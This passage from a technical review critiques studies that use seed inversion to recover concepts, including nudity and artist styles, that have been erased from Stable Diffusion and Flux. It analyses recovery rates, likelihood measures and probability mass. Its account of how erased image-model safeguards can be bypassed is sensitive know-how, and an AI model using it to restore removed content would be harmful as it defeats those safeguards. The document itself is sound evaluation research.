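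TINA's results also need a baseline, but Xiang and colleagues give no rate for the unerased model. AdvUnlearn offers a rough substitute, because the version that edits the text encoder is almost the same as the original model when the prompt is empty. If Xiang and colleagues used that version, its 70% for Van Gogh is close to what the unerased model would score. ESD, FMN, AC, MACE and RECE scored between 70% and 74%, and SPM scored 80%, so none of these six methods lowered the rate below that baseline.

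STEREO lowered the recovery rate to 44%. That is 13 fewer recoveries out of 50 pictures than for AdvUnlearn, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The rebuilt pictures kept the composition of the originals but lost the brushwork, bold colours and thick paint. Xiang and colleagues suggest this may be because STEREO's adversarial training disturbs the model's internal representation of the style, and because a style is spread more thinly across the weights than an object is. They point out that much of the style is still recoverable at 44%.

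This is the best sign in either study that an eraser can affect what a model regenerates from an inverted seed. It is not conclusive, because TINA's optimiser may work less well on the STEREO network, as null-text inversion did on SalUn. It would help to measure the remaining fixed-point loss at each noise level and to repeat the test with ReNoise. If ReNoise brought the brushwork back, the problem would be TINA's optimiser. Rusanovsky and colleagues did not include STEREO among their nine methods.

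Xiang and colleagues also examined the internal features of erased models. They ran 50 TINA seeds for each of four concepts (tench, church, parachute and garbage truck) through ESD models and recorded averaged features from the middle of the U-Net. They then plotted the seeds and features with t-SNE, which places similar data points close together in two dimensions. The seeds of the four concepts were mixed together, while the features formed four separate clusters. The researchers take this as confirmation that the visual knowledge persists.

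That inference is doubtful because the four groups of features came from four different networks. The seeds for tench went through the model with tench erased, the seeds for church through the model with church erased, and so on. The clusters may therefore reflect differences between the networks rather than between the concepts. Running ordinary random seeds through the same four networks would show whether they form clusters too.

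### Why captions worked in one study and failed in the other

Xiang and colleagues claim that erased models counteract a caption during inversion, based on a test with the ESD model for tench. In that test, plain DDIM inversion with text had a recovery rate of 30%, compared with 70% for TINA. Rusanovsky and colleagues got 78% using captions with an ESD model for the same fish, so the presence of text cannot determine the outcome.

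The inversion method clearly affects the results. In the same test, TINA's rate dropped to 46% when it used too few updates, with no text involved. EasyInv, another inversion method that Xiang and colleagues ran with an empty prompt, recovered a tench in only 24% of cases, fewer than plain inversion with a caption. In their paper on TINA+, the later version of TINA, they report that plain inversion with an empty prompt fails to restore the target faithfully even in the unerased model, so failures like these can happen without any erasure.

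Unlike the captioned baseline, ReNoise refines every step. Garibi and colleagues, who developed it, had already noticed that plain inversion is sensitive to the prompt and gives poor results for some prompts.

Guidance may be the other half of the explanation. Xiang and colleagues state a guidance scale of 7.5 for all generation. Their formula for standard inversion, however, contains only the plain prediction for the caption, which corresponds to a scale of 1. If they ran the baseline this way, the sampler added a term at every step that the inversion had not allowed for:

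$$6.5\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

In the unerased model, this extra term pushes the picture towards the caption. The result would differ from the original but would probably still show a tench. ESD trains the model to reverse the bracket. If the edited model has learned its target and its predictions for the empty prompt have not changed, the term becomes

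$$-6.5\,\eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

and pushes the picture away from tench at every step. The model would then indeed counteract the prompt, but only because generation used stronger guidance than inversion. With the same scale in both directions, an exact inversion would offset the push.

TINA avoids this problem by using an empty prompt. Its lead over the captioned baseline could therefore come partly from removing a mismatch in guidance and partly from its more accurate steps.

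This account remains a conjecture. Xiang and colleagues do not say what guidance the baseline used during inversion, and Rusanovsky and colleagues give no guidance scale at all. A fair test would run the captioned baseline on the erased and unerased models, with a guidance scale of 1 for both inversion and generation. If the erased model then rebuilt the tench about as often as the unerased one, that result would rule out the blocked-text explanation.

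The ESD model tested by Rusanovsky and colleagues rebuilt the fish even under captions describing it, so the right seed can overcome the edited response to the prompt. An empty prompt is still a better test because it rules out the caption and the guidance scale as causes of failure.

### Tests on other image generators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022. Each group also tested one other architecture, but with only one erasure method.

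Xiang and colleagues also tested PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. PixArt cannot draw a tench even before erasure, so they used ESD to erase parachutes. The erased model produced no parachutes when prompted, which makes PixArt a useful second case. TINA brought parachutes back in 70% of cases, and TINA+ did so in 84% (42 of 50), but they report no rate for unerased PixArt.

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested Flux, a newer rectified-flow model. Stable Diffusion's network predicts noise, while Flux's predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move. Flux can still generate images without randomness, so inversion applies to it too. They used RF-Inversion to compare the original Flux with versions from which an adaptation of UCE was meant to erase nudity or parachutes. For parachutes, the PSNR was 34.02 dB before erasure and 34.01 dB after. For nudity,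 it was 35.77 dB before and 35.76 dB after.

These numbers provide almost no evidence about erasure. EraseAnything, which introduces an eraser designed for Flux, had found that the UCE adaptation does not erase concepts effectively, as Rusanovsky and colleagues mention. The experiment therefore probably compares two models that can both draw parachutes. It does show that RF-Inversion reconstructs images accurately on Flux, so the same test would be practical on a model erased with an effective method.

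*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares several such erasers on Flux.1-dev, erasing three objects at a time and measuring how often they still appear. For church, golf ball and English springer, the rate fell from 78% in the unerased model to 18% with an adaptation of ESD, 10% with EraseAnything and 3% with the paper's own method. For garbage truck, gas pump and parachute, it fell from 98% to 0% with the ESD adaptation, 10% with EraseAnything and 7% with the paper's method.

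*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes two newer methods whose mechanisms would matter for an inversion test. EraseAnything trains a small adapter that changes the predicted velocity and suppresses attention to the words for the erased concept. Differential Vector Erasure needs no training and changes the velocity field directly, using the direction from the unwanted concept to a harmless one. It leaves the weights unchanged, so a tester would have to keep the correction on during both inversion and generation; otherwise the test would run on the original Flux.

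Results from Stable Diffusion may not carry over to rectified-flow models such as Flux. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) applied attacks developed for Stable Diffusion to erased Flux models and found that they restored little of the erased concepts. The paper's own attack restores the concepts by fine-tuning the model, which changes the weights under examination. Neither Rusanovsky and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues has run seed inversion on a Flux model whose eraser works on prompts, or on Stable Diffusion 3, which is also a rectified-flow model.

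## How likely are these seeds under the model's noise distribution?

A model with churches erased may still be safe in ordinary use if random sampling never yields the seeds that produce them. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how likely each seed is under the standard normal distribution, and concluded that pictures of erased concepts have seeds about as likely as those of other pictures. Their comparison of erased and unerased models supports this, but their measure is a very rough guide to whether random sampling would yield a given seed.

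### Likelihood reduces to length

The $d$ numbers in a seed are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so the density of the whole seed is the product of $d$ bell curves:

$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z_i^2/2}=(2\pi)^{-d/2}\,e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$$

Here $\|z\|=\sqrt{z_1^2+\dots+z_d^2}$ is the length of the seed. The density is far too small to handle directly, so researchers take minus its logarithm, the negative log-likelihood or NLL:

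$$\text{NLL}(z)=\frac d2\ln(2\pi)+\frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, $d$ is 16,384 and the first term is 15,056 for every seed, so the NLL varies only with the seed's length $\|z\|$. Each $z_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so $\|z\|^2$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. A random seed therefore has an average NLL of 15,056 + 8,192 = 23,248, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}\approx 90.5$. Its typical length is $\sqrt d=128$, and nearly all random seeds have lengths between 126 and 130.

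The seed with the lowest NLL, and so the highest density, is the one made up entirely of zeros. Its density is about $10^{3558}$ times that of a typical seed, yet nobody will ever draw it or anything close to it. There is very little room near zero in 16,384 dimensions. The probability of drawing a seed of length $r$ is the density times the size of the shell at that distance, which makes it proportional to

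$$r^{\,d-1}e^{-r^2/2}$$

Going from length 64 to length 128 divides the density by $e^{6144}$ but makes the shell $2^{16383}$ times larger, which is about $e^{11356}$. The product of density and shell size is therefore about $e^{5212}$ times larger at length 128. This product peaks just below 128, and almost all the probability lies in a thin layer around that length, known as the typical set.

During training, the network receives almost pure noise with a length of about 128 at the last timestep, and it performs poorly at other lengths. Rusanovsky and colleagues took one random seed and the caption "cat" and rescaled the seed to lengths of 0, 100, 128, 150 and 180. The NLL rose with length from 15K to 31.2K, but the all-zero seed produced a poor image even though it had the highest density. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image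 generation*, had already found that image quality and classifier accuracy both decline as the length moves away from 128 in either direction. A low NLL therefore does not mean that a seed will produce a good image. A seed is ordinary if its NLL is close to 23,248, so Rusanovsky and colleagues compare seeds with random noise rather than using the NLL as an absolute score.

### The relative distance

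For each concept, Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted an erased set $E$ of pictures that show the concept and a reference set $R$ of pictures that do not, taken from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They compared the NLLs of each set with those of random seeds, $\mathcal N$, using the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the smallest average shift in values needed to turn one distribution into the other. For two equally long lists of numbers, one sorts both, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. If one list holds 23,100 and 23,300 and the other 23,200 and 23,600, the gaps are 100 and 300 and the distance is 200.

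The relative distance is the ratio of two such distances:

$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R)=\frac{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(E),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(R),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

A value of 1 means that the two sets lie equally far from ordinary noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues hope for a high value, because a successful eraser should push the concept to unlikely seeds and leave everything else alone. They take a value below 1 as a sign that something is wrong with the model. The supplement to their paper gives these results:

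| Concept | All erased models | ESD | Unerased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 1.78–2.17 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Tench | 0.42–1.03 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh | 1.18–1.77 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| Parachute | 1.77–2.43 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 1.05–1.94 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Nudity | 0.54–1.45 | 1.45 | 1.37 |

They think even the highest value, for parachutes erased with ESD, implies considerable overlap between the seeds of the erased concept and those of the reference pictures, and they note that many erased models score about the same as the unerased one. They conclude that the erasers make a concept harder to reach through text, but that it can still be generated from plausible seeds.

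The comparison with the unerased model is the strongest part of this argument. Of the 42 erased models, 30 have a lower relative distance than the unerased model for the same concept, three have the same value to two decimals, and nine have a higher one. If erasure moved the concepts' seeds to improbable lengths, most of the 42 should have a higher relative distance.

The absolute values are much less informative. Tench scores 0.52 even in the unerased model, so a value below 1 does not by itself indicate a faulty erasure. Similarly, the score of 2.00 for church under ESD is not evidence of partial success, because church scores 2.06 in a model that draws churches on request.

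An eraser can also lower the ratio by damaging the model more generally. The EraseDiff model for nudity has a relative distance of 0.54, compared with 1.37 for the unerased model. Its nudity seeds are further from ordinary noise than the unerased model's, as they should be, but its seeds for the COCO photographs moved away even more.

### The published distances are squared

The supplement also lists the distances behind each ratio, and they are too large to be in NLL units. The distance for churches under ESD is 347.7K. Since the NLL cannot fall below 15,056, an average NLL that far from 23,248 would have to be above it, which would require seeds with a norm of about 840. Yet the one church whose NLL Rusanovsky and colleagues report has a value of 23.05K.

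The listed numbers also violate the triangle inequality, so they can't all be true distances. The direct distance between two points can't be longer than the route through a third. For nudity under ESD, the concept seeds are listed as 281.7K from ordinary noise, but the route through the reference seeds is only 210.5K (194.9K from noise to the reference seeds, plus 15.6K from there to the concept seeds).

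Both problems disappear if the numbers are squared distances. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, a common squared version of the earth mover's distance is

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

Rusanovsky and colleagues plot the NLLs for one model, EraseDiff with nudity erased. The concept seeds have a mean of 24.4K and a standard deviation of 486, and the reference seeds have a mean of 24.9K and a standard deviation of 335. For the distance between them, the formula gives $500^2+151^2\approx 273\text{K}$, and the supplement lists 269.1K. These values agree to within rounding, as do those for the model's other two distances.

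Taking square roots puts the distances back into NLL units. The distance from ordinary noise is then about 590 for churches under ESD and about 417 for the COCO photographs, so the ratio is 1.41 instead of 2.00. The ranking of the models and the comparison with the unerased model stay the same. But squaring exaggerates every contrast, including the one in the paper's illustration of a successful eraser, where a relative distance of 43 corresponds to an unsquared ratio of about 6.6.

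That illustration probably also explains a discrepancy in the paper. The text gives ESD's relative distance for parachutes as 2.49, while the supplement gives 2.43. The distances in the supplement, 386.0K and 159.1K, yield 2.43, so that is the value to use. The figure of 2.49 belongs to a made-up pair of distributions in the illustration, which the text cites at that point. The mismatch was already in the December 2024 preprint by Rusanovsky and colleagues, and it remained in the published version even though the results for AdvUnlearn changed.

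An NLL distance of 417 from the mean is 4.6 standard deviations, and a distance of 590 is 6.5. A random seed lands that far from the mean about once in a few hundred thousand draws in the first case and about once in ten billion in the second. By that standard, neither the churches nor the COCO photographs have seeds that sampling would produce. The differences in length are small, though. A seed with an NLL 590 below average has a length of 123.3, less than 4% short of the typical 128, and the network evidently still handles such seeds well. "As likely as other images" here means no more unusual than the seeds that inversion finds for ordinary photographs. It doesn't tell us how often a random draw would lead to a church, which depends on probability mass rather than density.

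### The scrambled church

Inversion might find a reasonable seed for any picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues test this by comparing the seed of the shuffled church picture with the seed of the original.

The original has an NLL of 23.05K. Its seed is therefore

$$\|z\|=\sqrt{2\,(23{,}050-15{,}056)}\approx 126.4$$

long, and its NLL is 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. About three random seeds in a hundred are at least that unusual. The shuffled picture has an NLL of 23.89K, which gives a length of 132.9 and puts it 7.1 standard deviations above the mean. Practically no random seed is that long.

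Rusanovsky and colleagues find this reassuring because the unnatural picture was less likely than a real church and, at 15 dB, less accurately rebuilt, so the analysis can distinguish the two. The published version adds a caveat, absent from the preprint, that when the rebuilt picture differs from the target, the NLL describes the rebuilt picture. The NLL is therefore informative about a given church picture only if the seed reproduces that picture.

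The paper's own table makes this result less reassuring. The shuffled picture is 642 from the average NLL of random noise. For the seven models with churches erased, the distance for the full set of church pictures is between 590 and 754, after taking square roots. The typical church is thus about as far out as the shuffled picture, and the church in the example, only 198 away, is an unusually favourable case. Squaring gives outliers extra weight, so a few odd pictures may account for part of this. The comparison may also hide a difference in direction, because the relative distance treats seeds that are too long and too short alike. The shuffled picture's seed is too long, while the other churches' seeds may be too short.

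Sets of seeds can differ from ordinary noise in different directions. Under ESD, the Van Gogh seeds are about 607 from ordinary noise and the COCO seeds about 456, but the two sets are 922 apart, so they must lie on opposite sides of ordinary noise, one too long and the other too short. A relative distance of 1.77 does not show this.

In another test, Rusanovsky and colleagues generated a picture from a seed with an NLL of about 80 million, which makes the seed roughly 12,600 long, a hundred times the normal length. They then inverted the picture and got a seed with an NLL of about 24K, close to that of ordinary noise. The new seed produced a similar picture, but the reconstruction was poor, at 19.6 dB. Since inversion can return a seed of nearly normal length even when the picture came from an extremely unlikely seed, a near-normal length is weak evidence that a picture is natural under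 the model.

### Generated pictures against photographs

The two sets in the ratio probably differ in more than whether they contain the concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues say they collected the concept pictures in the same way as Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) in *To Generate or Not?*, which introduced the UnlearnDiffAtk prompt attack. For that paper, GPT-4 wrote 50 prompts for each object, and Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated the target pictures. The recovery rates for objects are also consistent with 50 pictures per object. If Rusanovsky and colleagues followed this procedure, the unerased model generated their pictures of churches and tench, whereas people took the photographs in the reference set.

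A generated picture started from an ordinary random seed, so its inverted seed might be closer to ordinary noise than a photograph's, which would confound the ratio. Tench fits that expectation, but churches and parachutes show the opposite, so the pictures' origin is not the only influence, and their content seems to matter too. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) found that DDIM inversion pulls the numbers in a seed towards zero, most of all where the picture is plain, such as open sky. In SDXL, the standard deviation of the inverted seed was 0.87 in plain areas and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1 for true noise.

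Small shrinkages like these change the NLL a lot. If every number in a Stable Diffusion v1.4 seed shrank by 4%, the seed's length would drop to 122.9 and its NLL would fall by about 640, or seven standard deviations, which is as large as the distances for churches. The relative distance may therefore largely reflect how much plain background each set of pictures has. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would also account for why the seeds for Van Gogh's densely brushed paintings fall on the opposite side of ordinary noise from those for the photographs.

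A better reference set would contain pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated from similar prompts about other objects. Until someone runs that test, one can compare the same concept pictures in two models without COCO. For five of the six concepts, the ESD model's seeds are closer to ordinary noise than the unerased model's (for example, 590 against 643 for churches and 294 against 333 for tench). Van Gogh is the exception, at 607 against 578. The confound therefore casts doubt on treating 1 as a neutral value, but not on the finding that ESD barely changed the length of the seeds.

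The inversion method also affects the result. For nudity in the unerased model, the concept seeds are a distance of about 536 from ordinary noise with ReNoise and 847 with null-text inversion. With ReNoise, the NLL drops sharply with more refinements per step. The relative distance for parachutes in the unerased model is 0.59 on Flux with RF-Inversion, compared with 2.17 on Stable Diffusion. Relative distances can be compared only if the pictures, base model and inversion settings are the same.

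### Structure that length cannot detect

A seed can have the typical length of random noise and still look nothing like noise. If all 16,384 numbers are 1, the length is 128 and the NLL is 23,248, the average for random seeds. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, tested constant seeds, scaled to the most probable length, on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. Neither model produced a sensible picture from them, but both worked normally with random seeds rescaled to the same length.

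They also tested several checks for unsuitable seeds on nine faulty kinds. The NLL could not separate these from real noise, and some scored as much more likely than real noise. Checking whether a seed's length was typical caught a few but missed most. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught all nine. It compares the distribution of the numbers in a seed with the bell curve, so it rejects the constant seed.

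Bodin and colleagues applied this test to seeds inverted from 200 ImageNet pictures. Seeds that passed tended to rebuild their picture well, but so did many seeds that failed, including some that failed by a very large margin.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also limited, because it ignores where each number sits in the array. Sorting a random seed from smallest to largest number would change neither the test result nor the NLL, but it would replace the noise with a smooth gradient. Detecting this kind of pattern requires comparing neighbouring positions. Staniszewski and colleagues averaged the 20 strongest correlations within small patches of SDXL seeds and got 0.036 for true noise and 0.155 for seeds from DDIM inversion. ReNoise includes a term that penalises such correlations, so they may be weaker in its seeds.

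Abnormal lengths and patterns often occur together in seeds. In *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion*, Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio (2026) inverted pictures with little fine detail, such as sketches and low-resolution microscope images. They tested the seeds' lengths against the distribution expected for noise and measured the correlation between patches, and the two scores were strongly related. An abnormal length is therefore a useful warning of a pattern, although a normal length does not rule one out. Rusanovsky and colleagues report no test that would reveal a pattern in the erased models' seeds. Once the seeds are available, it would take little extra work to run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and measure patch correlation on the same church pictures in the erased and unerased models.

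## How many seeds lead to an erased image, and how much probability do they hold?

Inversion returns one seed for each picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues then searched for other seeds that lead to the same picture, and found as many as they tried for. They suggest that, with so many seeds, "fully erasing concept information may be intractable". But the chance of randomly sampling one of these seeds depends on their total probability, not their number, and the experiment did not measure that probability.

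### Finding more seeds for the same picture

The search starts from the erased picture, say of a tench, and an unrelated COCO photograph, which Rusanovsky and colleagues call the support image. Their sequential inversion block then has three steps:

1. Encode the support image and adjust the resulting latent until it decodes to that image as closely as possible.
2. Starting from this latent, adjust it again until it decodes to the tench.
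3. Invert the adjusted latent with the erased model to get a seed.

The first two steps minimise the distance between the decoded picture and the image it should match. For the tench, $\mathcal I_q$, the second step solves

$$z_0^{(s\to q)}=\arg\min_z\;\big\|\text{Dec}(z)-\mathcal I_q\big\|$$

with the support image's latent as the starting point. Each search takes 3,000 optimisation steps. For each concept, they chose five pictures at random and found at least ten seeds per picture, each from a different support image.

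The table gives the results from the supplement by Rusanovsky and colleagues. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two seeds, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

| Concept | PSNR, erased (dB) | PSNR, unerased (dB) | Recovery rate, erased | Recovery rate, unerased | Cosine distance, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 22.9–23.5 | 23.0 | 86–94% | 88% | 0.62 |
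| Tench | 27.1–28.3 | 27.4 | 42–58% | 50% | 0.73–0.74 |
| Van Gogh | 22.8–23.3 | 23.2 | 90–94% | 94% | 0.61 |
| Parachute | 27.6–29.4 | 28.1 | 74–86% | 84% | 0.79–0.80 |
| Garbage truck | 22.9–24.2 | 23.8 | 76–86% | 76% | 0.69–0.71 |
| Nudity | 28.7–30.3 | 29.5 | 98–100% | 100% | 0.72–0.79 |

These reconstructions are worse than those from ordinary inversion. Church, Van Gogh and garbage truck are all below the 25 dB threshold that Rusanovsky and colleagues set for high quality. At 23 dB, the typical error is about 7% of the pixel range, or 18 brightness levels, which is roughly twice the error for churches with a single seed. Tench has the lowest recovery rate, at 42–58% compared with 76–78% before. But there are only five target pictures, so one that the classifier keeps missing would lower the rate by 20 percentage points.

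In a larger search, Rusanovsky and colleagues found 1,000 seeds for one picture of a garbage truck in an ESD model with garbage trucks erased. The average cosine distance between them was 0.71, and the closest pair was 0.56 apart. They stopped at 1,000 but suspect there are more.

### Where the extra seeds come from

In an idealised sampler, each image latent has exactly one seed. Different seeds for the same erased image must therefore come from different image latents, which the decoder turns into nearly the same picture.

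The decoder can do this because it responds much more strongly to some changes in the latent than to others. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, measured this response in order to detect which pictures a model had trained on. If $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a small change $dz$ in the latent changes the picture by

$$\|dx\|^2 = dz^\top J^\top J\,dz$$

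Where this is close to zero, the latent can move some way without visibly changing the picture.

A toy decoder shows how this affects the search. Suppose it maps a latent $(a,b)$ to two pixels, $(10a,\ 0.1b)$, and the target picture is $(10,0)$, so the exact solution is $a=1$, $b=0$. If the search starts at $a=3$, $b=1$, gradient descent on the squared error corrects $a$ about 10,000 times faster than $b$. It soon reaches a latent close to $(1,1)$, with $b$ left over from the starting point. That latent decodes to about $(10,\ 0.1)$, almost the target. Each support image used as a starting point probably leaves its own remainder in the latent in the same way.

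Inversion can turn small differences between image latents into large differences between seeds. Suppose that, along some direction, the latents of real images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. An ideal sampler maps seeds with a standard deviation of 1 to this narrower distribution, so inversion stretches differences by a factor of 20. Two latents that differ by 0.05 in that direction have seeds that differ by 1.

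The search can also start from random latents instead of pictures. Rusanovsky and colleagues got a PSNR of 31.9 dB and a cosine distance of 0.54 this way, but they preferred support images because those gave more widely separated seeds. Drawing several latents from the encoder's narrow distribution for the target picture, with no search, gave essentially the same seed each time. Adding strong noise to those latents raised the cosine distance to 0.80 but reduced the PSNR to 13.1 dB.

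This explanation weakens the experiment as evidence about erasure. The first two steps produce all the variety using only the decoder, which erasers do not edit. Only the third step uses the erased network, to assign each latent a seed. The unerased model gives almost the same results throughout the table. Finding 1,000 seeds therefore adds little to what a single inverted seed shows about the erased model.

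### The sphere around the first seed

For one target picture, Rusanovsky and colleagues measured the distance from each new seed to the one found by ordinary inversion. The distances averaged 152.14, with a standard deviation of 2.72, or about 2% of the average. They varied similarly little for other pictures. The researchers conclude that the new seeds very probably lie on a sphere centred on the ordinary-inversion seed, and that one could collect any number of them by using more support images.

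Nearly equal distances are what one would expect in 16,384 dimensions, whatever the seeds generate. Two seeds of length 128 with cosine distance $\delta$ lie

$$128\sqrt{2\delta}$$

apart. A distance of 152 corresponds to $\delta\approx 0.71$, or an angle of about 73°. If the seeds all have about the same length and make about the same angle with the first one, they must be about equally far from it.

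Ordinary random seeds cluster even more tightly around a sphere. Their distance from any given seed of length 128 averages 181, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, or 0.5%, yet most of them have nothing to do with the picture. One could test whether the sphere of radius 152 has any special meaning by running the model from random points of length 128 at that distance from the first seed. If they rarely produced the picture, the sphere would only describe where the search ended up.

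The angles between seeds are more informative. The cosine between two independent random seeds averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/128$, so their cosine distance averages 1, with the same standard deviation of about 0.008. The distance for tench, 0.74, is more than 30 standard deviations below that average. The seeds for a picture are far apart, as Rusanovsky and colleagues say, but they are much more similar to each other than independent random seeds are.

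One can treat each seed as a shared part plus an individual part. If the individual parts are unrelated, the shared part accounts for a fraction $1-\delta$ of the squared length, about 26% for tench and 38% for church. Averaging the 1,000 garbage-truck seeds would cancel most of the individual parts and leave the shared one. Running the erased model from the shared part plus fresh noise would test whether the shared part is enough to produce the truck. Some of the shared part may be a trace of the picture itself, since Staniszewski and colleagues could make out the coarse shapes of objects in inverted seeds.

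The probability that a random seed comes within a cosine distance of 0.71 of a given seed is below $10^{-300}$, which suggests that the seeds the search found for one picture are very rare. But a concept covers an enormous number of pictures, so its total probability can still be substantial, as it is for churches in the unerased model.

The distances also provide a check on the seeds' lengths. For Van Gogh's style under ESD, a Euclidean distance of 147.2 and a cosine distance of 0.61 imply a length of about 133. The supplement's NLL distance implies 134 after taking the square root. The church seeds also have lengths of about 133. These lengths put the seeds' NLLs seven to nine standard deviations above the average for random noise, too far for random sampling to produce them. Leftovers from the support image could explain the extra length, because inversion would magnify any that are larger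 than the natural variation of image latents.

### Why density is not probability mass

The probability that a random seed falls in some region is the density added up over that region. A single seed has a density but zero probability, so even 1,000 single seeds together have zero probability. The probability of drawing a seed that produces the concept therefore depends on the size of the region around those seeds in which the model still generates it.

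The change-of-variables formula separates the two. If $x$ is an image latent and $z$ is its seed, the density with which the model generates $x$ is

$$p_\theta(x)=p(z)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first factor is the seed's density under the standard normal distribution, and the NLL measures only this factor. The second is the factor by which inversion stretches or shrinks a small volume around $x$. When this second factor is small, the images near $x$ all come from a tiny range of seeds.

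In one dimension, suppose a model draws a church whenever its seed lies between 1.0 and 1.2. After erasure, the same churches come only from seeds between 1.100 and 1.101:

| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that give a church | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.100 to 1.101 |
| Density at seed 1.1 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Probability mass of churches | 0.0436 | 0.00022 |
| Churches expected in 10,000 random draws | 436 | 2 |

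Erasure has made churches 200 times rarer. Yet for a typical church, inversion would find a seed near 1.1 in either model, with almost the same NLL, and the model would redraw the church perfectly. A test based on reconstruction and seed density would therefore miss the change. It appears in the second factor, which falls from 1 to 1/200 if the churches cover a range 0.2 wide in both models.

In a real model, the probability mass could fall sharply with even less visible change. If the region of seeds for a concept became just 0.1% narrower along each of the 16,384 dimensions, its volume would shrink by a factor of about 13 million. The remaining seeds could have the same lengths as before. Rusanovsky and colleagues' data are compatible with both a fall of this kind and no fall at all.

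Even the density of the finished image is a poor guide to what a model usually generates. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density and found that they looked like cartoons. Random sampling does not produce these images, just as it does not produce the all-zero seed.

### Estimating the mass by sampling

The simplest estimate is the share of random seeds from which the model generates the concept. For a prompt $c$, the probability mass is

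$$M_\theta(c)=\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\,G_\theta(z,c)\ \text{shows the concept}\,\big]$$

The probability of drawing a seed that leads to an erased image has to be stated for a particular prompt or set of prompts. The usual test of erasure estimates it for one prompt. For example, the tench counts by Gandikota and colleagues show an eightfold fall in this probability under a prompt that names the fish. Repeating the count with the empty prompt and with related prompts, such as "an angler holding a catch", would estimate how much probability remains when the prompt doesn't name the fish.

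Random sampling takes many images when a concept is rare. If 1,000 random seeds produce no tench, the rule of three puts the share of seeds that would produce one below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below one in a million takes about three million images, none of them with a tench. The unerased model needs the same test. If it produced a tench from only one in 10,000 seeds under the empty prompt, it would produce none from 1,000 seeds about 90% of the time, so getting none from the erased model would be very weak evidence that the erasure worked.

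Classifier mistakes also limit how low the threshold for forgetting can be set. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) defines forgetting as keeping the probability that the model generates something similar to the unwanted data below a chosen threshold. That threshold is 18% on ImageNet, where the classifier is right about 82% of the time, and 2% on simpler sets of digits and faces, where classifier accuracy is about 98%.

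In one of their examples, the probability held by an erased concept passed to the concepts whose seeds lay next to its own. They erased the digit 1 from a small image generator, a variational autoencoder whose seeds have only two dimensions and so can be mapped. Before erasure, the region of seeds for 1 shared its longest border with the region for 8. Afterwards, seeds that had produced a 1 most often produced an 8, and next most often a 3.

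Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, made the same kind of count for diffusion models that take no text. They drew 5,000 random samples and measured how far the number of images from the erased class had fallen. An adapted version of ESD reduced images of fish by 42%, ships by 58% and cars by only 9%, while their own method reduced them by 59%, 72% and 61%. They ran ESD briefly and without access to the data the model should keep, so these numbers do not represent ESD at its best. Still, the results show that random sampling can reveal large differences between erasers even when there is no prompt to block.

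### Estimating it from exact likelihoods

Inversion can also give the density of a picture if it keeps track of how volumes change along the way. Song and colleagues, in their paper on the probability flow, used a continuous form of the change-of-variables formula to do this. If the flow from image to noise is $dx=\tilde f(x,t)\,dt$, then

$$\ln p_\theta(x_0)=\ln p(x_T)+\int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot\tilde f(x_t,t)\,dt$$

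The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot\tilde f$ measures how fast a small volume expands at each point. The first term on the right is minus the seed's NLL, and the integral accounts for the change in volume. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) describes the result as exact, up to the accuracy of the numerical solver.

This still gives the density of one picture, while mass covers all pictures of the concept. Comparing two models connects them. Let $M$ and $M'$ be the concept's mass before and after erasure, under the same prompt. Then

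$$\frac{M'}{M}=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{p_{\theta'}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]$$

where the average runs over pictures of the concept that the unerased model generates under that prompt. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio is 1/200 for every church, so the mass falls 200-fold.

For real models, a few pictures with very large ratios could dominate this average. The average of the logarithms is steadier, and it cannot exceed $\ln(M'/M)$. If the log-likelihood of church pictures fell by 3 on average, at least $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of the original mass would remain. That would be much stronger evidence of survival than a seed's NLL. However, the bound is useless if the erased model still draws churches, but of quite a different kind, because the sampled churches could then become far less likely while the total mass stayed the same.

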